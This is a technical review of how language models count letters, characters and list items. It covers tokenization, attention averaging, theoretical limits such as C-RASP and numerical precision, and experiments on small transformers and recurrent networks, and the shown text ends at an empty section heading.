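# How language models count characters, tokens and list items

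## What a language model must do to count

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a whole word or part of a word, that reaches the network as an integer. Nearly all current models are transformers, which have no built-in counter. A model that counts correctly has learned some way to do so in training, and it must output the answer as another predicted token.

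Most research on the subject uses one of four tasks. The best known is counting letters in a word. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) starts from the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", which OpenAI's GPT-4o got wrong at the time. By November 2025 the most advanced models could answer that question, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), but small changes, such as adding an extra r to the word, still caused errors. The same paper offers evidence that developers had trained recent models on the "strawberry" question, so although it illustrates the task well, it is a poor test of whether a model can count letters.

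A less obvious counting task is continuing text of fixed width, such as an old email or a scanned article. The model has to start a new line when the next word will not fit, so it must count the characters since the last line break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with lines of at most 50 characters. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it, it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the correct prediction is a line break.

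The other two tasks use whole words. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) asks models how many times "apple" appears in a list that consists of that word written ten times. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) asks for the number of items in a bracketed list, which it calls list cardinality. The list cardinality of [the, quick, brown, fox] is 4.

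### Tokens

Before the network runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with the 256 possible byte values as its tokens. It finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size (50,257 tokens for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). Common words end up as single tokens, and rare ones stay in pieces. As the guide *Tokens & Embeddings* points out, the merges depend only on frequency, so the tokens need not match syllables or meaningful parts of words.

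Splitting text into subword tokens is a compromise between using whole words and using single letters. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, explain that a vocabulary of whole words would be enormous, while a model working letter by letter would need far more prediction steps to write the same text. They report that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The older GPT-4 tokenizer splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry". The blogger legoktm (2024), in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*, gives the integers for those pieces as 496, 675 and 15717.

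GPT-4 receives only those three integers, in that order, for the word. The number 675 does not indicate that its token contains an "a" and a "w", or that the token is two characters long. Facts about a token's letters and length are sub-token information, and a model has to learn them separately for each token.

Splits also vary considerably between models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok. The same spelling question may therefore be a rather different problem for different models. Splits also depend on context within a single model. GPT-4 splits "unbelievable" into three tokens when the word stands alone, but uses a single token when a space precedes it, as in an ordinary sentence.

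Splitting words into tokens does not make letter counting impossible. In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) proves that the number of times a letter occurs in a word equals the sum of its occurrences in the word's tokens. "Strawberry" has three r's whether it is split into "st", "raw" and "berry" (0 + 1 + 2) or "str", "aw" and "berry" (1 + 0 + 2). Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the letter counts for every token and add them up. Whether any trained model does this is an empirical question, and Boman reports no experiments on it.

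### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The token's integer ID determines which row is used. That row, a vector, is the starting state at the token's position.

From there the vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because every layer reads from it and writes to it, while the stream itself does no processing. The stream can have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. A layer's output stays in the stream for later layers unless one of them cancels it.

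Each layer has two parts, attention (A) and an MLP, or multilayer perceptron (M). Given an input vector x, the layer first computes x′ = x + A(x) and then x″ = x′ + M(x′).

Attention carries information from one position to another. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At each position a head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, never to later ones, and the weights add up to 1. It then computes

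r = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

where the a's are the weights and each v is a vector that the head derives from the residual stream at one position. After a further linear step the head adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. Note that r is an average and not a total. If n tokens all supply the same vector v, then r equals v, whether n is five or ten.

The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. Information that depends on several tokens therefore has to come through attention, although an MLP block can transform it afterwards.

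The final step is the output step, or unembedding. It holds a vector for each token in the vocabulary and multiplies it with the final state of the residual stream to give that token a score, or logit. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. In a counting question, the total can therefore affect the answer "3" only by changing the score of the token "3" relative to the others. The model then appends the chosen token to the text and runs again. Some answers take more than one run. For example, Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes 11 as two separate digits.

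### Looking inside

Four methods supply most of the evidence about how models count. Two of them read the internal vectors and two change them.

A linear probe is a simple predictor trained on a model's internal vectors. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used the form z = Wh, where h is the vector at some layer, W is a matrix fitted to examples, and z holds one score for each possible count. They tested each probe on words that were not in its training data, so that it could not succeed by memorising them. A good result shows that a simple formula can recover the count from the vector. It does not show that the model uses the count, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses.

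The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which token ranks highest at that point. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *PatchLens* that the result is approximate. Later layers may replace the top-ranked token, and information those layers use may not appear as a top-ranked token at all. A probe could therefore clearly detect a count that the logit lens does not show.

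In activation patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it, researchers save internal vectors from one run and use them to overwrite the corresponding ones in a run on a different input. Datta and colleagues, for example, pair a "clean" prompt asking for the number of a's in "apple" (one) with a "corrupted" prompt asking for the number of p's (two). They measure the model's preference for the clean answer by D, the score of that answer minus the average score of its two strongest rivals. Then they copy one vector from the clean run into the corrupted run and calculate

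restoration = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

A value of 1 means the single vector fully restored the preference for the clean answer, and 0 means it had no effect. A negative value means the component works against the correct answer. Patching can thus show that the information at one place is enough to shift the output.

Ablation removes part of a model's computation instead of replacing it. Venkatesh set the output of one MLP block to zero, while Gurnee and colleagues deleted only a few chosen directions from the residual stream. If the model's behaviour changes, that behaviour depended on the part that was removed.

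Interventions are stronger evidence than readings, but patching one site at a time can miss effects that arise only when two sites change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates that, in an idealised mathematical case, single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of the possible models with two sites, and 71.4% with five. Boman cautions more generally that if an intervention at some stage reduces errors, this shows that the system is sensitive to that stage, but not that the stage is the one root cause.

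### Access, addition and readout

A transformer must do three things to count. It must access the units by extracting what each token contributes to the count, add up these contributions across positions, and put the total into its answer, a step called readout.

| Task | Access: what each token must supply | Addition | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in a word | How often it contains the letter | Letter counts over the word's tokens | A number |
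| Characters in a line | Its length | Lengths since the last line break | A line break or the next word |
| Repetitions of a word | Whether it is that word | Matching words | A number |
| Items in a list | Whether it begins a new item | Items between the brackets | A number |

The tasks differ most in the first step. If "hen" replaces "fox" in the list [the, quick, brown, fox], the number of items is still 4 and the number of characters is the same, but the number of o's falls from two to one. If "rhinoceros" replaces "fox" instead, the list still has 4 items, but the line grows by seven characters. A model can therefore count list items without knowing the letters or the length of each token. To count letters, it must know which letters each token contains. To count the characters in a line, it needs only the length of each token, which is also sub-token information but much coarser, since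 one number per token is enough for every line of text.

Counting a repeated word is even easier in this respect if the word is a single token, because every repetition then arrives as the same integer. Venkatesh confirmed that each list of ten words came to exactly ten tokens in all five models he tested. Lists of varied items are more complicated because an item may span several tokens, and the model has to tell where each item ends and the next begins. Ait Hou and colleagues built this into their experiment by including lists of random strings, which had about four times as many tokens per item as lists of common words.

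The tokenizer can change how much of the task is access to the letters and how much is addition. When "strawberry" is a single token, a model that has learned how many r's the token contains can recall the number, with nothing to add across positions. When the word is split into "st", "raw" and "berry", the model needs the count for each token and must add the three counts. If the user types the word with spaces between the letters, a trick legoktm describes, each letter becomes its own token, and counting the r's is much like counting items in a list.

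Line-breaking differs from other counting tasks in its last step, because the model uses the total without stating it. The model must compare the number of characters so far with the line width and the length of the next word to choose between that word and a line break. A model could be good at this and still be unable to state the line's length.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why models miscount, each placing the failure at a different step. The first, hidden letters, is that tokenization leaves the model with too little information about the letters inside its tokens. Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues propose this for character-level tasks in *The Strawberry Problem*. The second, limits of attention, is that attention cannot keep track of every item as the input gets longer, so the model never forms an accurate total. The third, readout failure, is that the correct total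 is present in the residual stream but does not reach the answer. Datta and colleagues propose that later components suppress it, while Garcia (2026) proposes in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* that it lies in a direction that barely affects the digits' scores.

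## What has been proved about counting by transformers

An attention head returns an average, which is the starting point of the argument that attention limits counting. Suppose a head gives equal weight to n tokens, of which k are targets. If each target supplies the value 1 and every other token 0, the head outputs k/n. Five targets among 10 tokens give 0.5, and so do 10 targets among 20.

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that later layers cannot undo this if the model has neither position information nor a causal mask (the rule that a position receives nothing from later ones). Such a model produces the same vectors for "10" and "1100" because half the digits in each are ones. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point by writing a list twice, which doubles every count but leaves the averages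 unchanged.

### Recovering a count from an average

An attention head can encode the number of targets, k, by attending equally to the targets and to one fixed token that is always present, such as the marker at the start of a text, and hardly at all to anything else. The weights add up to 1, so the fixed token gets 1/(1+k). If it supplies the value 1 and the targets supply 0, the head outputs r = 1/(1+k), which is 1/6 for five targets and 1/11 for ten. A later layer can then recover k as 1/r − 1. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line break serves as such a fixed token, or attention sink, when the model counts characters.

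"Hardly at all" has a cost. A head turns its raw scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score, so no weight is ever exactly zero. If the fixed token and the targets score T and u other tokens score 0, the fixed token's weight is

1 / (1 + k + u·e^(−T))

Rounding still gives the right k if the last term is below one half, which requires T to exceed ln(2u). That threshold is 7.6 for 1,000 other tokens and 12.2 for 100,000, so the scores must grow with the length of the text, though slowly.

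Precision is a more serious problem. The outputs for k and k + 1 targets differ by 1/((k+1)(k+2)), or roughly 1/k², which is about 0.000025 near k = 200. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values are about 0.00003 apart near 1/200. Some neighbouring counts therefore round to the same number. For example, the outputs for 202 and 203 targets, 1/203 and 1/204, both round to 0.004913. This is only an illustration, because real systems may compute attention in higher precision and a model can spread a count over several heads.

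### When the vocabulary outgrows the vectors

So far the head has been able to tell targets from other tokens perfectly. Yehudai and colleagues ask what happens when the vocabulary is too large for that. In their main task, Query Count, the model must output how many times the last token of a list occurs in it. For "a a b b a c c d a" the answer is 4. Their results depend on the list length n, the vocabulary size m and the dimension d of the model's vectors.

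If d is at least m, one layer with one head can solve the task. Each token in the vocabulary gets its own dimension, so "a" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "b" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. A head that attends equally to the nine tokens above outputs (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9), which is a histogram of the list. The MLP block then picks the entry for "a" and multiplies it by 9. If the length of the lists varies, the model also needs position information to compute the multiplier.

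If d is smaller than m, some vectors must overlap, so each copy of one token adds a little to the count of another. Yehudai and colleagues prove that when m is at least 2d, some pair overlaps by at least 1/√(2d−1), on a scale where identical vectors overlap by 1. For d = 64, this bound is 0.089. At that overlap, the histogram's count is off by about 2.8 in a list with 32 copies of the target and 32 of the overlapping token.

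A second construction, CountAttend, works with far fewer dimensions than tokens. The last token attends only to copies of itself, so each of the c copies gets a weight of 1/c, and a position tag on the last token carries that weight into the output. The MLP block must then turn 1/c into c. Yehudai and colleagues prove that this step takes a number of hidden units proportional to n, because the block approximates the curve 1/x with straight segments and needs a new segment every few counts.

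That proof covers an MLP with a single hidden layer that outputs the count as one number. A language model's task is easier, because it only has to pick the right number token. If x = 1/c and the token for each number j is scored as 2x/j − 1/j², the correct token always gets the highest score, without any MLP. For x = 1/3, the tokens "2", "3" and "4" score 0.083, 0.111 and 0.104. But the margins shrink very quickly as the counts rise, so precision is again the obstacle.

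Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound for any number of layers L. For some list of N + 1 tokens, the error is at least

N/2 − R(HK₁K₂)^L / (m^(1/d) − 1)

where H is the number of heads, R the maximum length of the token vectors, and K₁ and K₂ limit how much the attention and MLP weights can magnify differences. The reasoning is that in a crowded space two tokens must lie close together, so replacing N copies of one with N copies of the other barely changes the output, even though the correct count changes by N. At realistic sizes the bound has no force. With m = 100,000, d = 4,096, 32 heads, 32 layers and the other constants at 1, the subtracted term is about 5 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem allows perfect counting.

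Counting the most frequent token is a harder task, and the bound proved for it does not depend on the size of the weights. The proof uses a list whose halves each contain no repeats. The highest count is 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they do not, so the model has to compare the halves in full. In a one-layer model, all information about the first half must pass through the attention output, so the dimension times the number of heads times the bits of precision must grow at least in proportion to the list length n or the vocabulary size m, whichever is smaller. The argument fails for two or more layers, because the first layer can mix information across all positions.

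Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with dimension d = 16, 32 or 64 on lists of 50 to 200 tokens, with vocabulary sizes m from 16 to 512. Error relative to the expected count rose with vocabulary size until the models did no better than always guessing the average count. With more dimensions, layers or heads, this happened at larger vocabularies. The paper describes a sharp transition at d = m but also reports that performance "degrade[s] steadily". All models were trained for 3,000 steps, so too little training may explain some of the error at large vocabularies.

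The team also tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on lists of 5 to 30 numbers. Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2 did much worse as the lists grew, while Qwen 2.5 and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 declined less. Crowding probably doesn't explain these declines, because each list used only two, four or eight different numbers and the models' vectors have thousands of dimensions.

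### When the list is long and repetitive

Barbero and colleagues study length instead of vocabulary. They compare a list with the same list after its last token is repeated once more, and prove that the model's final vectors for the two become arbitrarily close as the list grows. One extra token among n changes an average by only about 1/n, so each layer passes nearly identical vectors to the next. Once the difference falls below the model's numerical precision, the model must give both lists the same answer and therefore miscount at least one. The gap between 1/(1+k) and 1/(2+k), which shrinks as k grows, is a simple case.

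When Gemma 7B was given strings of ones to count, the difference between the vectors came close to the limit of numerical precision at about 50 digits. With mixed digits, the vectors converged only in longer strings. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

Barbero and colleagues found related errors in Google's Gemini 1.5. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, the model began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first, which fits their result that an early token has more routes through the layers to the final position than a late one. In the counting tasks, errors grew rapidly with length, and "100" was by far the most common answer. They take this as a sign that the model was estimating.

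The theorem assumes that position information fades with distance. Most current models use rotary encodings, which rotate vectors by an angle that depends on position. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that position information does not always fade with these encodings, but they still found convergence in an untrained layer with all four position schemes they tried. The theorem also requires the repeated token to come last, but in a normal prompt some text or a marker follows the list. It does not give a length at which counting fails, so the Gemini errors are consistent with it but could have other causes.

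### Counters as programs

Other researchers study which counting procedures a transformer can carry out on inputs of any length. Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced C-RASP, a small programming language for studying this question, in *Counting Like Transformers*. Its central operation counts the positions so far that meet a given condition. A program can add, subtract and compare these counts, count the positions where a comparison holds, and finally output yes or no.

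To check whether brackets balance, for example, the program counts "(" and ")" up to each position, marks every position where ")" outnumbers "(", and counts the marks. It accepts the text if there are no marks and the totals are equal. It therefore rejects "())(", where the totals are equal but ")" outnumbers "(" after the third character.

Yang and Chiang prove that a standard transformer with a causal mask and no position encodings can run any C-RASP program. A start marker lets the model use averages in place of counts. At position i, it stores each count C as C/(i+1), and because all counts there have the same divisor, comparing the stored values gives the same result as comparing the counts. The transformer needs at most as many layers as the program has levels of nested counts, which is two for the brackets. Conversely, C-RASP can reproduce any fixed-precision transformer of this kind.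 According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), the power of C-RASP therefore lies between that of finite-precision and infinite-precision transformers.

C-RASP can only compare sums of counts, for example to check whether a text has more a's than b's. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can also multiply counts. Take a text with three a's, four b's and an end marker. One attention head computes the share of a's, 3/8. The MLP block keeps this value at the b's and sets it to 0 elsewhere. A second head then averages the results over all eight positions to get (4 × 3/8)/8 = 12/64, which is the product of the two counts divided by the square of the text's length. The construction uses no position encodings and no causal mask. Barbero and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply to it because the end marker occurs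 exactly once and so acts as a fixed token.

Sälzer and colleagues also trained transformers to judge whether the number of b's was at most the number of a's raised to a power from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on strings of up to 500 letters, the range used in training, and at least 94% on strings of 501 to 1,000. They conclude that C-RASP leaves out some things transformers learn easily. But high accuracy does not require an exact count, because a good estimate is enough to answer most of these yes-or-no questions.

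### What a transformer will learn

A transformer may be able to represent a counter without ever learning it. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) considers a hypothetical learner that sees the correct output for every input up to length n/2. The learner selects the simplest transformer that fits these outputs, by a measure that penalises large weights and attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then for large enough n the selected transformer is also correct up to length n.

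In practice, whether a task had a C-RASP program predicted well whether models would generalise to longer sequences. Huang and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested them on sequences of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, 13 had programs in a version of C-RASP with some position information. The models generalised on those 13 and failed on the other four. Comparing two counts has a program, but parity (deciding whether a count is even or odd) does not.

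This matters for exact counting because the last digit of a number shows whether it is even. A program that found the last digit of a count directly from a list of any length would also solve parity, which no C-RASP program can do. The guarantee therefore covers judging which of two items is more common, but not writing out exact counts of arbitrary size.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for C-RASP as a whole, the length of training examples needed to generalize to longer inputs grows faster than any computable function of the program's size. For C-RASP₊, a restricted version that matches fixed-precision transformers, the bound is exponential. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) extends numerical bounds to fixed-precision models with many layers.

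In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of some bounded tasks to the size of the program they require. Testing for more than k a's takes a very short program, since k can be written in a few digits. The number of training examples needed is at most polynomial in k. A program can also compute parity for counts up to 2k, but it must list every even number, and the bound becomes exponential in k. These are only upper bounds, but they are consistent with experiments in which models learned the first task almost perfectly and failed at bounded parity even for k = 50. Finding the last digit of a count is hard for the same reason. To recognise that the digit is 7 for counts below 100, a program can list 7, 17, 27 and so on up to 97.

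### How production models differ

Each theorem covers a setting that differs from production models in at least one way. Production models typically have dozens of layers, a causal mask, rotary encodings and 16-bit numbers, and developers train them by gradient descent on a sample of text.

| Result | Precision | Position information | Layers | What production models violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
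| Histogram (Yehudai and colleagues) | Finite | None if the length is fixed | One | Their vocabulary is larger than their vector dimension |
| Converging vectors (Barbero and colleagues) | Finite, for the effect on counting | Fades with distance | Any fixed number | Rotary encodings need not fade, and text usually follows the list |
| Running C-RASP (Yang and Chiang) | Unlimited | Causal mask only | Up to the program's nesting depth | Precision is limited |
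| Multiplying counts (Sälzer and colleagues) | Grows with the logarithm of length | None, and no causal mask | Up to the number of counts multiplied | Precision is fixed, and there is a causal mask |
| Learning C-RASP tasks (Huang and colleagues) | Unlimited, except for attention scores | Learned for each position, or none | Any fixed number | Encodings are rotary, and training covers only a sample of inputs |
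| Number of examples (Zetzsche and colleagues) | Fixed, for C-RASP₊ | Causal mask only | Any fixed number | Gradient descent does not search all possible programs |

Every real model has limited precision, but that alone does not explain errors on short lists. A vector of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, far more than any practical count needs. How high a model can count therefore depends on how it has learned to encode the count in that vector.

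## Small models trained from scratch to count

To find out how models learn to encode a count, researchers train small models only on counting. They generate all the examples themselves, so they know exactly which counts each model has seen, and they can change one part of the architecture while keeping the data the same. The results do not carry over directly to large language models, which have seen an unknown number of lists in pretraining and learned to count only as a by-product of predicting text. Researchers can look for a small model's method in a large one, but if a four-layer model fails to count, that does not show that a forty-layer model would fail too.

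### Counting past the training range

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, tested whether models learn inductive counting, which means adding one each time by a rule that works beyond the lengths seen in training. They trained transformers with one, two or four layers, and five kinds of recurrent network, to output a running count at every position, such as "1 2 3" for "a a a". Training sequences had up to 50 tokens and test sequences up to 100.

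In this plain version, "51" never appears as an answer in training, so the model isn't trained to give it. Transformers whose training data also included the sequence "1 2 3 … 100" learned to recite it but still scored 0% on counts above 50.

Chang and Bisk therefore introduced a shifted start, in which each sequence began with a number and the model counted on from there, so that "45 a a a" led to 46, 47 and 48. Training covered every answer up to 100 but never more than 50 a's in a sequence. Position numbers also began at a random value, so training included high positions, and only the number of a's was new in the test.

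They used two other main tasks. In modular counting, the count returns to zero after every tenth "a". In selective counting, the sequence mixes ten kinds of token, and at each position the model gives the number of times that position's token has occurred so far. No count exceeds ten, so only the length of the sequence is new to the model.

The table gives the four-layer models' accuracy, in percent, on positions beyond the training length. The transformers differ in how they encode position. Sinusoidal and learned encodings add a position vector to each token's vector, the scalar encoding stores the position in a single dimension, and the rotary encoding changes only the attention weights.

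| Model | Shifted start, best of five runs | Shifted start, median run | Modular, best run | Selective, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no encoding | 46.1 | 39.2 | 11.8 | 100 |
| Transformer, sinusoidal | 48.6 | 36.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, learned | 51.9 | 26.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, rotary | 98.9 | 96.6 | 11.8 | 52.5 |
| Transformer, scalar | 83.8 | 30.7 | 12.1 | 98.2 |
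| Simple recurrent network | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85.3 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network from 1997) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S4 (2021) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 72.9 |
| Mamba (2023) | 97.5 | 51.7 | 16.6 | 97.0 |
| RWKV-v6 (2024) | 93.8 | 84.0 | 12.8 | 100 |

The best runs all scored at least 97% within the training range, except that transformers with rotary or no positional encoding reached only 11.8% on modular counting. These scores are upper bounds because Chang and Bisk report each run's best checkpoint.

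The rotary transformer scored 98.9% when the test sequences were twice as long as the training sequences. When they were four times as long, accuracy fell to 22.1% (trained on 50 tokens, tested on 200) or 30.9% (trained on 25, tested on 100), so the high score may not reflect inductive counting. Chang and Bisk know of no general method that a transformer could be using for this task.

### Why traditional recurrent networks extend the count

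A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries a vector, its state, from each step to the next. The simple version computes

hₜ = σ(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

where xₜ is the current token's vector, σ is a nonlinear function, and the weights W, U and b are the same at every step. This suits the shifted start very well. Suppose the state represents the number to output. A training sequence that starts at 30 reaches 51 after 21 a's, so the network already knows the state for 51 and the step that leads to it. In the test it arrives there by a longer route, but each step is one it has practised. A single layer was enough for a perfect score.

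A transformer processes all positions at once, and a position can use an earlier position's result only in the next layer. As Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues point out in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026), a counter that passed a running total from token to token would need a new layer for each step. A four-layer transformer must instead measure how many a's there are, and its training never included a count of 51.

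In *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers*, Berni, Vullo and Kavuncu (2026) found that reusing the same layer several times did not improve results on the shifted-start task. They trained models on sequences of up to 25 tokens and tested them on sequences of 200. An ordinary four-layer transformer averaged 26.7%, and a model that ran one layer eight times averaged 26.0%. Eight loops give only eight steps in a row, far fewer than one per token. Looping did seem to help on a task of repeated lookups, where six loops scored about 66% and six separate layers 61%, though each was run only once.

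### Why transformers depend on the position encoding

The modular results follow from how attention averages vectors. If every token is "a" and the vectors contain no position information, the average is the same at every position, even if rotary encoding changes the weights. The model therefore always gives the same answer and is right about one time in ten. Adding a marker at the start of the sequence makes the average vary with position. With the marker, both kinds of transformer reached 100% accuracy within the training range, but no more than 42% beyond it.

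Transformers with sinusoidal or learned encodings appear to solve the task by subtraction. Chang and Bisk propose that these models find the first token and subtract its position from the current one, modulo 10. As evidence, they show that one-layer models with these encodings can learn to pick out the first of many identical tokens, while models with rotary or no encoding cannot. The internal vectors also form ten clusters, one for each last digit of the position. The scalar encoding lets a model find the first token but does not produce the clusters, which is consistent with its failure on longer sequences. Arguably none of these models counts a's, since the subtraction works only because every token is an "a".

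Selective counting, by contrast, requires a token to attend to its own copies wherever they are, so the attention weights should depend on the tokens and not on their positions. Rotary encoding makes the weights vary with distance, and the trained models did not learn to cancel this effect. Adding an explicit start marker raised the accuracy of a one-layer transformer without position encoding from 9.3% to 99.5%, but raised the accuracy of one with rotary encoding only from 29.9% to 68.2%.

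Leaving out position encoding works well only on some tasks. *TRA* (2025) found that transformers without it generalised only weakly on several others, and suggests that the first token's signal becomes too diluted as the input grows. Transformers generalise more easily on tasks that only compare counts, as the C-RASP results predict. The small transformers that Zetzsche and colleagues trained on majority tasks were at least 96.8% accurate on longer strings.

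### Why newer recurrent networks do worse

Traditional recurrent networks are slow to train because each step has to wait for the one before. S4, Mamba and RWKV leave the nonlinear function out of the state update, so hardware can process a whole training sequence in parallel. Each update can then only rescale or mix the old state and add something to it. Chang and Bisk suspect that the newer designs lose the ability to count because of this restriction.

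Some linear recurrent networks provably cannot do modular counting, such as tracking parity (whether a count is odd or even). Suppose a network's state is one number h, and each token changes it to a·h + b. If a lies between 0 and 1, as in Mamba, a long run of identical tokens moves h steadily in one direction until it settles or exceeds the available precision. Tracking parity requires h to return to earlier values, which it does if a = −1 and b = 1, since h then alternates between 0 and 1. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that the limit also holds for updates that mix several numbers, if all their eigenvalues (the factors by which they stretch the state) are positive or zero. Allowing eigenvalues down to −1 took networks of Mamba's type from guessing to a perfect score on parity, in tests of up to 256 tokens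 after training on at most 40.

Counting modulo 10 requires cycling through ten states, for example by rotating the state 36 degrees at each token. S4 can rotate its state because its eigenvalues can be complex, and *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) proves that a single layer of this type can count in cycles. That fits the scores of 100% for S4 and 16.6% for Mamba. But S4 applies the same update to every token, which may be why it is weaker at selective counting.

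The proof does not explain Mamba's results with shifted starts. Mamba's best run reached 97.5% and its median run 51.7%, so the design can do the task, but training often fails to produce a model that does. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) suggests what may be the reason, which is that long inputs produce states that never occur in training. Changing only the training procedure enabled Mamba and RWKV to handle longer inputs in that study, though it mostly concerned ordinary text.

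Later experiments mostly confirm the advantage of the older designs. In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), simple recurrent networks and LSTMs trained on sequences of 2 to 10 tokens did well at 500 tokens on tasks similar to modular counting, while Mamba largely failed. *M²RNN* (2026) tested another older design, the GRU, on tracking the order of three items as they swap places. After training at 128 tokens, the GRU scored at least 99.5% at lengths up to 512.

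However, this advantage may not extend to keeping many counts at once. In *Tasklets*, Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained 24 architectures with roughly 150,000 to 200,000 parameters each. The LSTM and GRU were clearly best at adding digits modulo 10. In the counting task, a model read 124 tokens and then had to output how often each of four tokens had occurred, and all four answers had to be correct. Nearly every architecture did poorly, even though the test sequences were no longer than the training ones. The questions come after the sequence, so a recurrent network has to keep a count for every token it might be asked about in a small state. Chang and Bisk's simple recurrent network was also weakest when it had to keep ten counts.

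### Comparing tokens or keeping an inventory

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, studied what attention and the MLP block each contribute to counting in a one-layer transformer. They used the histogram task, in which the model outputs, for each position, how often that position's token occurs in the whole sequence. For "A B D D B B" the answer is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. Most sequences had 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32. The models had no position encoding and no causal mask. The researchers varied the size of the token vectors and the number of hidden units in the MLP block from 1 to 128.

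One of the two strategies described is relation-based counting, in which attention compares the tokens with each other. Each token attends to copies of itself and to a start marker, as in the 1/(1+k) construction, and one hidden unit is enough to read the marker's share of the attention.

In inventory-based counting, attention averages the whole sequence, and the MLP block has one hidden unit for each token in the alphabet. In the example, the average is 1/6 A, 3/6 B and 2/6 D. At a position that holds B, the residual stream adds one full B, bringing the amount of B to 1.5. Each hidden unit subtracts 1 from the amount of its own token and outputs zero if the result is negative. Only the unit for B stays active, at 0.5, and multiplying this by the sequence length of 6 gives 3, the number of Bs.

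The width of the MLP block largely determines which strategy a model can use. A model with fewer hidden units than tokens in the alphabet cannot keep an inventory, so it has to compare tokens. With standard softmax attention, comparing tokens requires a start marker. Without the marker, the attention weights on the tokens always add up to 1, so nothing that all tokens share can encode the count. Softmax models without the marker came close to 100% accuracy only when the vector dimension and the number of hidden units were both at least about the size of the alphabet.

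Trained models showed signs of both strategies. One model with a start marker and only two hidden units reached 99.9% accuracy. When Behrens and colleagues fed its MLP block artificial mixtures of vectors, the predicted count followed the marker's share of the mixture and hardly depended on the other tokens. In models with a wide MLP block and no marker, the predicted count followed the share of the token at the current position. When both strategies were possible, the team could not determine which one a model had learned, and it may have learned a mixture of the two.

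When the vectors had fewer dimensions than the alphabet had tokens, models without softmax tended to overcount, but some were still almost perfect because the answers are whole numbers and rounding removes small errors. Softmax helps further because it can make the weights on non-matching tokens very small. Behrens and colleagues prove that, with softmax, the number of dimensions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the alphabet size. At least for sequences of ten tokens, these results qualify the sharp transition that Yehudai and colleagues describe when the vocabulary size exceeds the number of dimensions. With 30 tokens and the same amount of training, the models did worse.

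These models also lacked layer normalization, a step in nearly all language models that rescales each vector to a standard size. Shaffy and colleagues added it to a single attention layer that counts spaces among up to L tokens. They prove that if the model must output the count as one number, its largest weight vector must grow in proportion to L without normalization, but only as L^(3/4) with trainable normalization after attention. A model that scores each possible count separately can keep its weights bounded, but here too the gap between the correct count's score and the next highest shrinks as L grows. The models they trained with normalization after attention showed the same difference.

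### Counting within marked regions

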